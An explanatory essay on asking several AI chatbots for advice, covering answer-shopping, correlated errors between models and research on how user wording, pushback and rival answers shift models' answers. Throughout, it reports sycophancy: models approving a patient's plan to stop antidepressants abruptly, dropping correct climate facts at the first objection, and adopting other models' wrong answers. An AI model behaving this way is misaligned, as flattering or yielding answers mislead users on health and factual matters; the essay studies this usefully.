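# Asking several AI models for advice: second opinion or answer-shopping

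## What happens when people ask several AI models

Asking several AI models for advice means putting the same question to two or more chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and considering all their answers before deciding what to do. It resembles seeing another doctor before an operation, but each extra answer is nearly free, takes under a minute, and can be kept private. Comparing answers can reveal mistakes that would go unnoticed with only one model. People can also keep asking until they get an answer that approves of something all the earlier ones warned against.

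In an invented case, a patient has taken an antidepressant for eight months, feels well, dislikes the side effects and plans to stop on Saturday without going back to the doctor who prescribed it. The patient describes the plan to three models. One replies that stopping all at once can bring on withdrawal symptoms and a relapse, and that the doctor should plan a gradual reduction. A second gives much the same advice. The third replies that stopping is a reasonable choice after eight good months and lists a few symptoms to watch for, and the patient stops on Saturday as planned.

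People take this sort of question to chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and that a quarter or fewer report using them for medical advice. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier US survey in which 160 people, 31% of those who had used ChatGPT for health information, changed medications because of what they read there. Some may have done so with a doctor's agreement.

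Each model in the case is an *adviser*, meaning an AI model or a person whose answer someone consults before deciding. The three together form a *panel*, a set of advisers who answer the same question for the same person. The warnings look like *protective disagreement*, an objection from a model to the user or another model that would have stopped or slowed a mistake. They count as protective only if stopping really was a mistake. Models can also be overcautious and warn against a sound plan, and on Friday night the patient can't tell which kind of warning this is.

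A person's *selection rule* is how they get from several answers to a single decision. This patient acted on any approval, so one favorable answer out of three was enough. A patient who followed the majority would not have taken the tablets, because two of the three answers were against it, and one who stopped at any objection would have needed only one of those warnings to decide against them. Few people could state the rule they follow, and this patient probably never thought of having one.

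Suppose the patient asked the last model to find out whether the other two were right, and would have accepted another warning as settling the matter. The last answer was then a *second opinion*, meaning a further answer (even a third or fourth) sought to test the first, whichever way it comes out. If the patient would instead have gone on to a fourth model and a fifth, that was *answer-shopping*, which means asking further advisers until one gives the wanted answer, then setting the others aside. The chat histories could be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what the patient would have done after another no. A patient seeking a second opinion would probably also have kept asking if the first answer had been yes, since a welcome answer needs testing too, while a shopper would have stopped.

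The model may have approved the plan because of an ordinary error about the drug. It may also have done so because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants, even when that makes the answer less accurate or worse for the user. The patient's message presented the plan as nearly settled and mentioned feeling well, which gave the model plenty to agree with. The answer alone doesn't show which cause was responsible, but a sycophantic model might well have advised against stopping if the patient had sounded frightened of it.

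### Two kinds of check

Asking several models might protect the patient in two ways, and people easily run them together because one act can deliver both.

Comparing answers from several models can expose errors. If one answer warns a patient that withdrawal symptoms are a serious risk and another doesn't mention them, at least one answer is deficient, and the patient knows what to look into without knowing any pharmacology. This cross-check works only if the models make different errors and the reader investigates conflicts even when the answer they liked may turn out to be wrong.

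A single model can also be enough to warn a patient about an error in their plan. Asking more models raises the chance that at least one will object, but also the chance that at least one won't.

Either protection can fail while the other holds. Three models might give the same facts about the drug, but only some might advise against the plan. There is then no factual error to find, and only the warning protects the person asking. Or all three might advise against the plan while one misstates how long withdrawal lasts.

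Suppose the patient likes the approving answer. The patient may then dismiss the warnings as generic, as advice to see a doctor that anyone would get, or as failing to account for how well the last eight months have gone. The patient reads the approving answer for its instructions and scrutinizes it less than the others, so comparing the models becomes a weaker check on its errors. The comparison can still help with facts that the patient has no stake in. If the models give different figures for how long the drug stays in the body, the patient may still notice and look it up.

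The warning is less effective because it can work only by changing what the patient does. A patient who acts on any approval will go ahead with the plan as soon as one model agrees, however many others warn against it.

There is some evidence that people scrutinize chatbot answers unevenly. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a report from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025. All of them followed the news and used chatbots at least weekly, and they shared their screens while they worked. They made an effort to verify an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high, and checked less when it felt correct. One interviewee in India tested ChatGPT's answers on gold against their own thinking. In both countries, the most common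 way to verify an answer seemed to be comparing it with another chatbot's.

Together, those findings imply that people turn to another model when an answer seems wrong to them and can stop when it seems right. Applying this to the patient is an inference, and it has weak points. An answer can feel correct and still be unwelcome, as bad news often is. The stakes of stopping a medicine ought to prompt the patient to check any answer. The CNTI team also deliberately gave few counts, because interviews of this kind can't show how common a behavior is.

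Most interviewees took the presence of links in an answer as a guarantee of quality and seldom opened them. One American reasoned that there was no need to double check because you can always do it. Having three chat windows open could reassure people in the same way, even if they never compare the answers.

### How people come to hold several answers

The simplest way to ask several models is to open another tab. For *One Is Not Enough* (2026), Pyo, Lee and colleagues asked ten people in their twenties, all regular users of at least two models, to keep a diary of their use for four days, and then interviewed them. All ten had a main model and used others as needed. Four used the others to verify answers, usually by copying an answer into another model and asking whether its key claims were correct. One student pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT, said it came from Claude and asked for a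 response, hoping to start a debate. A designer asked Gemini to find evidence for something ChatGPT had written, then gave the evidence to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct.

Four of the ten sometimes stayed with a familiar model because a new one would know nothing about them. A patient who has discussed side effects with one model for months and then types two lines into another has in effect asked two different questions, which may explain part of any disagreement between the answers.

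Asking again is even easier when a single product lets users switch modes from a menu. One of the diary keepers moved between Gemini's slower "thinking" mode and its fast mode, and saw the fast one as a lower-ranked assistant for trivial edits. A patient could switch modes in the same way to get another answer about the tablets, though both answers would come from the same company.

People can also ask the same model again. A computer science student in the diary study said that when a result disappointed him, he stayed with the same model and would "grill the model until it passes the criteria". This differs from answer-shopping because he was supplying test cases, and whether an answer passes them doesn't depend on what he hopes. The patient has no such test, so rewording the question until the model says yes would not show that the answer is right.

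Some products, such as Perplexity's Model Council, send one question to several models at once and show the answers together. *LLMartini* (2025), a research project, built a similar website to study how people compare and combine models' answers. Someone shopping for approval in separate tabs can stop at the first yes and never see the objections that other models would have given. When the answers appear together, the warnings are on the same screen as the approval, so ignoring them takes a little more effort.

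### How many people use more than one chatbot

Published figures range from a fifth of users to more than nine in ten, largely because they measure different things in different groups of people.

Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* has the broadest sample. It found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini in February 2026. The chart doesn't show how many used both, but if only about half of adults use any chatbot, at least 18% or so must use both (44 plus 24, less 50). That is over a third of all chatbot users, not counting people who pair ChatGPT with Copilot or Claude.

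Zou, a researcher at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks, which was Zou's measure of relying on more than one.

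These numbers are probably too high for the general public, even though Zou weighted the sample to match the population of AI users. The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel of survey takers, and a quarter of the ChatGPT users among them said they paid for it themselves. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a Harvard working paper that used the card records of 174 million consumers. Only 2.9% of them were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. If half of those consumers use chatbots, about 6% of chatbot users were paying. Card records may miss some subscriptions, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

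The figures are even higher in samples of enthusiasts. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) recruited mainly through Reddit forums and professional networks for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of 170 active users, 82% had used two or more models in the past six months and 53% had used three or more. In the questionnaire for *LLMartini*, 93% used at least two.

A low estimate comes from the analytics firm Apptopia, whose app data show that one in five AI users now uses several apps (Fortune, 2026). The share was one in 20 at the end of 2023, according to TechFinitive's *ChatGPT's AI dominance is waning badly*. Counting apps leaves out anyone who opens a second chatbot in a browser, so the increase is more informative than the share itself.

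Probably at least a third of American chatbot users, and a large majority of keen users, have a second chatbot. But having a second chatbot doesn't mean consulting it on every question. In a poll that Ipsos (2026) ran with the research group Epoch AI, a third of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on only one day, and 62% said they did just one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. People who use AI this lightly can't often be asking several models the same question.

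The CNTI interviews help explain why people have several chatbots. Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues found that some interviewees were loyal to one, including people who had never paid for it. They had spent time customising it, and their long chat history made its answers more personal and let them look up old ones. Others had accounts with several services and switched when they reached the limit on free use. A few of these people hadn't yet decided which chatbot suited them. Other interviewees used specialised tools for different purposes, such as one for programming and another for emails or personal advice, or one for work and one for home. They had strong views about which was best at what, but those views showed no consistent pattern across people.

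None of these reasons involves looking for agreement. A patient who reached a free-use limit just after the first warning could continue with another model, get a second answer without seeking one, and then be tempted to choose between the two.

Using several chatbots does not show that people shop for answers. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans meals with Gemini has asked each question once, and Zou's 43% consists of people who divide their tasks this way. Those who do ask more than one chatbot the same question may be checking the answer, as four of the ten diary keepers were. Telling answer-shoppers from careful users requires knowing which answer they acted on when two conflicted, but these surveys only counted the chatbots people use.

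The companies' records would not supply it either, since, as Zou points out, a platform's usage data do not cover what its users do on other platforms. The company whose model warned the patient has a record of a conversation that ends with the warning, while the approval the patient got ten minutes later is in a competitor's logs.

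## How independent the answers of different models are

Two of the patient's three models warned against stopping the tablets. The second warning adds a good deal if those models tend to make different mistakes, but little if they tend to make the same ones, because whatever misled one would then probably have misled the other. *Error correlation* (r) measures how strongly two advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. When r is 0, one adviser's errors don't help predict the other's, and when r is 1, they predict them exactly.

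### Why correlated advisers add little

Suppose the patient asks several models how many weeks withdrawal would last. Averaging the answers cancels part of the error if some are too high and others too low, but not if all of them are too high.

The standard formula assumes N equally accurate advisers, with the same correlation r between any two of them. Let s² be the variance of each adviser's errors, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Adding the N errors together gives a variance of Ns² for the advisers taken singly, plus N(N − 1)rs² for the links between them. Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N², which leaves s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. A panel of n independent advisers would leave s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of advisers*, which is how many independent advisers would reduce error as much as the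 panel of correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For three models at r = 0.78, the effective number of independent advisers is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.78), or about 1.2. The second and third models together add less than a fifth of an independent adviser. Asking more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.3 here.

The formula leaves out any error that the models share on average. If they all tend to overestimate the length of withdrawal by a week, the average of a hundred models will also be a week too long. The formula also suits numerical estimates better than advice such as "stop" or "don't stop", which can't be averaged. For that kind of advice, the effective number is only a rough guide.

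### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they considered only the questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right. On Helm, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

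When two typical Helm models both failed, a person comparing their answers would have seen the same wrong answer in 60% of cases and two different wrong answers in the other 40%.

The figure of 0.78 comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models' training data might have included the outcomes of some older questions, so Spiro also left out the 27% that all three got right with extreme confidence. The mean correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage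 points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared bias.

Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models are effectively a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is probably too strong. Part of any forecasting error comes from the event itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing in common except not knowing the outcomes. The human correlations also come from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. Still, the Metaculus community did much better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so the outcomes were more predictable than the models' errors might suggest.

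Asking the same model again helps even less than asking a different one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from four families on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Errors from separate runs of one model correlated at 0.68 on average, and errors from different models at 0.40. At those rates, ten answers from one model would be equivalent to 1.4 independent answers, and ten from different models to 2.2. In the paper's simulated prediction market, where copies of one model bet against each other, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether five or forty copies took part. A single copy working alone got 70%.

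Questions about popular misconceptions may raise such correlations, since every model's training text contains the misconceptions. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found higher correlations on back-of-envelope numerical estimates, 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At 0.59, thirty answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

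Most of the models in these tests are small or old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mean correlation was 0.46 on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions that were easy for most of the models, and 0.38 on a harder test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. Their mean error correlation was 0.44, which makes the six worth 1.9 independent judges. At correlations like these, three models are worth about 1.6 or 1.7 independent advisers, which is more than the forecasting test implies.

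Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. If the key is right, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have found the correct answer to those problems.

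Some pairs of models, though, may be close to independent on some kinds of question. Across the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models strayed from the expected answers in much the same pattern, with a mean correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 with each other. But earlier versions of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 in the forecasting test, so a low correlation on one kind of task may not hold on another.

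### Everyday advice

Many of the questions people ask chatbots, unlike exam questions and forecasts, have no right answer. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. Asked for a life-changing book, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they said computer science 90% of the time. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models mostly gave the same second answer.

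Collier did this work alone. The models were queried without any memory of a user, so a chatbot with months of someone's conversations in memory might give less standard advice. An independent recount got slightly different figures but the same pattern. KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* also describes a study in which more than 70 models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative writing prompts.

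The book question has no correct answer, so it is unclear what correlated errors would mean there. An index fund is ordinary sound advice, which a group of human financial advisers might also give. The experiment is better evidence that people learn little by asking several models the same question. A person who has asked one model about the $10,000 can guess what the other 64 will suggest, and hearing it three times could make a conventional answer feel like a researched one. Collier found that specific details about the user's situation did change the answers.

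Models can also share a bias on tasks that call for judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labeled the reasons students went wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels, and their mistakes tended to be in the same direction.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Spiro proposes several causes. The companies train their models on much of the same internet text, including its errors and usual ways of framing things. They then use similar methods to make the answers more helpful, and nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer. The forecasting test could not distinguish between these causes.

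Begin and colleagues did isolate one of them, preference training, in which a model learns to favor answers that people or other models have rated more highly. They compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The error correlation between runs of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. These results show that preference training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more reliably, but not whether it also makes different companies' models more similar.

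Common origins explain some of the overlap. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of matching wrong answers was higher for models from the same company, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and two on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised the rate by about eight points on Hugging Face. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. No public information connects the two, but the result suggests that a model with a new brand name may not be a new model. Another possible cause of overlap is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) suggests that distillation may be why some Chinese models stayed closest to the consensus in an informal test of twelve models, but it has no direct evidence for this.

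Asking models from different companies makes the answers only slightly more independent. Among Chen's 15 models, the mean correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on the easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones. Ability seems to matter too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an error correlation of 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies.

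It doesn't follow that the patient should pick the most unusual model available. The chance that two advisers are both wrong depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models judging claims that are in fact false. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, then

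share both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second, compared with 4% if there is no correlation. The measured drop in shared error was also small, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second method showed no drop. If the model from a different family is less accurate, its extra errors can easily outweigh the benefit of its independence.

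### The dispute over baselines

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common but the questions, because some questions are harder than others. For example, two models might answer every easy question on a test correctly and each independently miss 40% of the hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong on 20% of the test, so someone who knew only those totals would expect both to be wrong on 4% of it. Both are actually wrong on 8% (40% of 40% of the hard half), and the correlation between their errors across the whole test is 0.25.

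Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this undermines much of the evidence that models agree too much. They reanalyzed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Accounting for difficulty removed a large part of the apparent excess agreement, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

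Jo and colleagues also show why this doesn't settle the matter. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so a question that every model gets wrong looks hard even if they all just learned the same myth. When only OpenAI's models were analyzed, the excess agreement almost vanished, and it reappeared as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They don't decide whether the excess agreement on Helm is real. On Hugging Face, they conclude that some of it is, because the models clustered by who had made them and how, rather than by the subjects they were good at.

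*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tried to avoid the problem by measuring difficulty with a separate set of open models. Adjusting for this measure left the correlation among the leading models almost unchanged. This may not answer the objection, because the leading models' errors were almost unrelated to the open models' errors. A question's difficulty for the open models may therefore indicate little about its difficulty for the leading ones, in which case adjusting for it would have had little effect on the correlation.

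The dispute matters less to the patient than to researchers. The effective number depends on the plain correlation, whatever its cause, and three models mislead the patient just as badly if they all fail because a question is hard as if they all learned the same myth. The cause does affect what to do next. If the models share a myth, an adviser with a different background might not believe it. If the question is hard because the prompt leaves out information, another model given the same two lines will struggle too, and the patient needs someone who knows more, such as the doctor who has the medical history.

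### What agreement and disagreement are worth

When two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, by the same arithmetic their agreement is much weaker evidence at the correlations measured above than it would be if they were independent.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
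| 0.46 | 71% | 11% | 17% | 86% |
| 0.78 | 76% | 16% | 7% | 82% |

A single model has an 80% chance of giving the patient the right answer. Agreement from a second model would raise that chance to 94% if the two models' errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.78 between their errors, it raises the chance only to 82%.

Tests of real models also find that agreement is only a weak sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and measured how well agreement among a model's repeated answers predicted that the majority answer was right. The rank correlations ran from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which repeated its answers more often than the others but was no more accurate. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37%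 of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of all the claims tested were false, because they came in contradictory pairs, so the share should be lower for the statements people usually check.

Disagreement is rarer than agreement but more informative for the patient. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they are equally accurate, the chance that the first was right falls from 80% to 50% at every correlation in the table. Higher correlation means that disagreement reveals fewer errors. The second model would contradict the first on 80% of the first model's errors if the two were independent, but on only 43% at a correlation of 0.46 and 18% at 0.78.

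A second model can help without answering the question itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured the probability that a second model assigned to the wording of the first model's answer. Low probability flagged likely errors, including ones that the first model had stated with confidence. Sending only the flagged questions to a stronger model achieved much of the accuracy of using that model for every question.

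The patient's two warnings are some evidence against the plan, but much weaker evidence than warnings from two independent doctors would be. The third model's approval conflicts with them, so at least one model is wrong about the plan, unless the patient worded the question differently the third time. Because the models' answers are correlated, someone shopping for approval would have a harder time finding it, so a single approval after several warnings deserves particular suspicion. None of this shows which model is wrong, and a fourth would probably share many of the first three's errors. A pharmacist would be a better next adviser because they learned about the drug in other ways and can ask what else the patient takes.

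## How the user's wording and a rival answer move a model

The patient told each model that the last eight months had gone well and that the tablets would stop on Saturday. Someone frightened of withdrawal might have asked whether stopping suddenly was dangerous. Both people need the same information, but their wording invites different answers, and sending the same message to three models gives all three the same slant. The patient may also go back to a model that gave a warning and tell it that another AI approved of the plan, so that it has to respond to a rival answer as well as the patient's hopes.

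### How a belief gets into the question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people's beliefs affect what they look up and what they learn from it. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated whether each term leaned toward risks or benefits. The assistant's ratings correlated with people's beliefs at 0.34. Only 8% of people said they had chosen a term to confirm what they thought, and leaving them out hardly changed the result.

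On six assigned topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, the correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.24, and only 9% to 34% of the search terms leaned either way. But a message to a chatbot can include the user's plan, history and mood, so it probably has more room than a search term of a few words for both a leaning and useful facts.

To test whether the slant of a search term affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one side of a topic, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's beliefs afterward differed in the direction of the term they had used, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the results had changed people's minds, rather than the terms themselves. Answers from GPT-3.5 to one-sided questions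 had a similar effect, even though the answers also mentioned the other side. In another experiment, students looked up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. In the benefits group, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% in the risks group.

GPT-3.5 is now old, but newer models also lean toward the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, from 17 companies, and had another model count the supporting and opposing considerations in their answers. It reports that all 102 gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, with no trend toward more sycophancy over time. These counts don't measure whether the support was deserved, and perhaps most people bring reasonable plans. Still, choosing models from different companies is unlikely to remove this tendency.

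A shared leaning toward approval makes unanimous approval much less informative. Suppose three models err independently, and with neutral wording each approves 80% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones. All three would approve 51% of sound plans and 0.8% of bad ones, a ratio of 64 to 1. If hopeful wording raises each model's approval rates to 95% and 60%, all three would approve 86% of sound plans and 22% of bad ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. These rates are invented, but unanimous approval becomes less informative whenever wording raises approval of bad plans proportionally more than approval of sound ones.

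A warning can become more informative for the same reason. In this example, a model is four times as likely to warn against a bad plan as against a sound one when the wording is neutral, and eight times as likely when it is hopeful. The patient received two warnings even though the message invited approval, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

A model may also be swayed by what it already knows about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users, written to tempt the models into agreeing when they shouldn't. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality belonged to a different invented user. The model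 that has discussed side effects with the patient for months has more facts to work with, but it may also be more likely to agree.

### Why searching again didn't help

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether people correct for a one-sided search when they can search again. They asked 130 people to look up caffeine's health effects and had half of them search a second time. Final beliefs correlated with initial beliefs at 0.58 after one search and 0.73 after two. The difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could have missed a modest benefit from searching again, but it found no sign of one. Participants could change their search terms the second time, whereas someone who pastes the same message into a second chatbot keeps all of the slant in its wording.

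Prompting people to think about the problem before they searched cut the effect by about half. These participants had to imagine how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. Among them, the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks was 0.87 points, compared with 1.67 among people who got the prompt only afterward.

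Showing people broader answers changed their beliefs without any effort on their part. In one study, 793 people asked a custom chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got an answer that aimed to be relevant and accurate, while the other half got one of about the same length that covered pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the broader answer ended up with more positive beliefs about aging (3.98 against 3.40) and rated it just as useful and relevant. Search engines that returned broader results also shifted beliefs without seeming less useful.

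In another of the experiments, making everyone search for both the benefits and the risks of caffeine reduced the influence of prior beliefs only from 0.64 to 0.55, as measured by the slope linking beliefs before and after the search. Broader answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. If the evidence strongly favors reducing an antidepressant gradually, an answer that gives equal space to stopping at once would mislead the patient. A broader answer should include the considerations that the patient's message left out, with an honest account of how strong they are.

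### What happens when the user objects

So far the user has only hinted at a preferred answer. Many users go further and tell the model that it is wrong.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on AI and climate science that tested how models respond when users push back. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by inventing evidence. Every model abandoned some of those answers. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that about eight in ten concessions came at the first objection.

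When models abandoned a correct answer, they did so at the first objection eight times in ten. Combined with the share of answers that changed, this suggests that roughly a quarter of all the correct answers changed at the first objection. Ignorance doesn't explain this. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that models explained established climate facts correctly 88% to 96% of the time when nobody was pressing them.

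Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the UNESCO report doesn't give separate results for each model in this experiment. Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped calling it false in five of nine conversations. In four of those five, it did so after Illingworth said he was a climate scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, but they suggest that an average over 15 models can hide large differences.

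*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who was confident that a wrong option was right. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option 4% of the time, GPT-4 80%, and a very small Qwen model 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% without the claim to 18% with it.

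GPT-5's 4% seems inconsistent with the UNESCO result. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5 faced pressure only once in PARROT, while the UNESCO researchers kept arguing. Another is that PARROT's wrong options were chosen without regard to how convincing they were. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, instead used the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They also tested suggestions of the right answer on questions that a model had missed. Across both kinds of question, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. A patient's mistaken belief is probably more like the plausible wrong option, because people tend to believe things that sound right.

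The kind of pressure also matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested three models with questions about images. When the user appealed to authority, sycophancy rates were about 51% in GPT-5.4-Mini and 52% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 17.5% in Gemini 3 Flash. When the user expressed conviction, the rates for all three were between 10% and 18%. A patient who insists they are sure may therefore sway a model less than one who mentions being a nurse.

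Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes University of Arizona research on seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of them alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement as the conversation went on, and all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. If the patient argued with a model like that, its advice on Friday night could depend on when the conversation ended.

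### When another model's answer enters the chat

Pasting one model's answer into another, as one of the diary keepers did, is a sensible way to look for mistakes, but the second model's answer isn't independent because its prompt includes the first answer.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how much rival answers sway 23 open models of moderate size. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading answers attributed to other models. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that models changed to the others' wrong answer.

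| What the other models did | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| All agreed on a wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All agreed and stressed their certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All agreed and gave a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Suppose a second model working alone would catch 80% of the first model's errors. If seeing the first answer has the effect in the table's top row, the second model would catch about 71% of them on general knowledge and 46% on factual recall. The patient would do better to get the second answer in a new chat and compare the two answers afterward.

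Some of this yielding is reasonable, because models gave way most on their weakest subjects, and an unsure adviser should listen to others. Some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, since these were less likely to be guesses. When four peers gave wrong answers, the models still abandoned about one in seven of the answers they had kept on general knowledge and a third of those on hard science.

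The number of models that agree also matters. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports an earlier test in which the conformity rate of Llama 3 70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter made models more likely to keep a correct answer, while a dissenter with a different wrong answer gave little or no reliable help. If the patient reports the approval but leaves out the other warning, the model lacks information that would help it stand by its advice.

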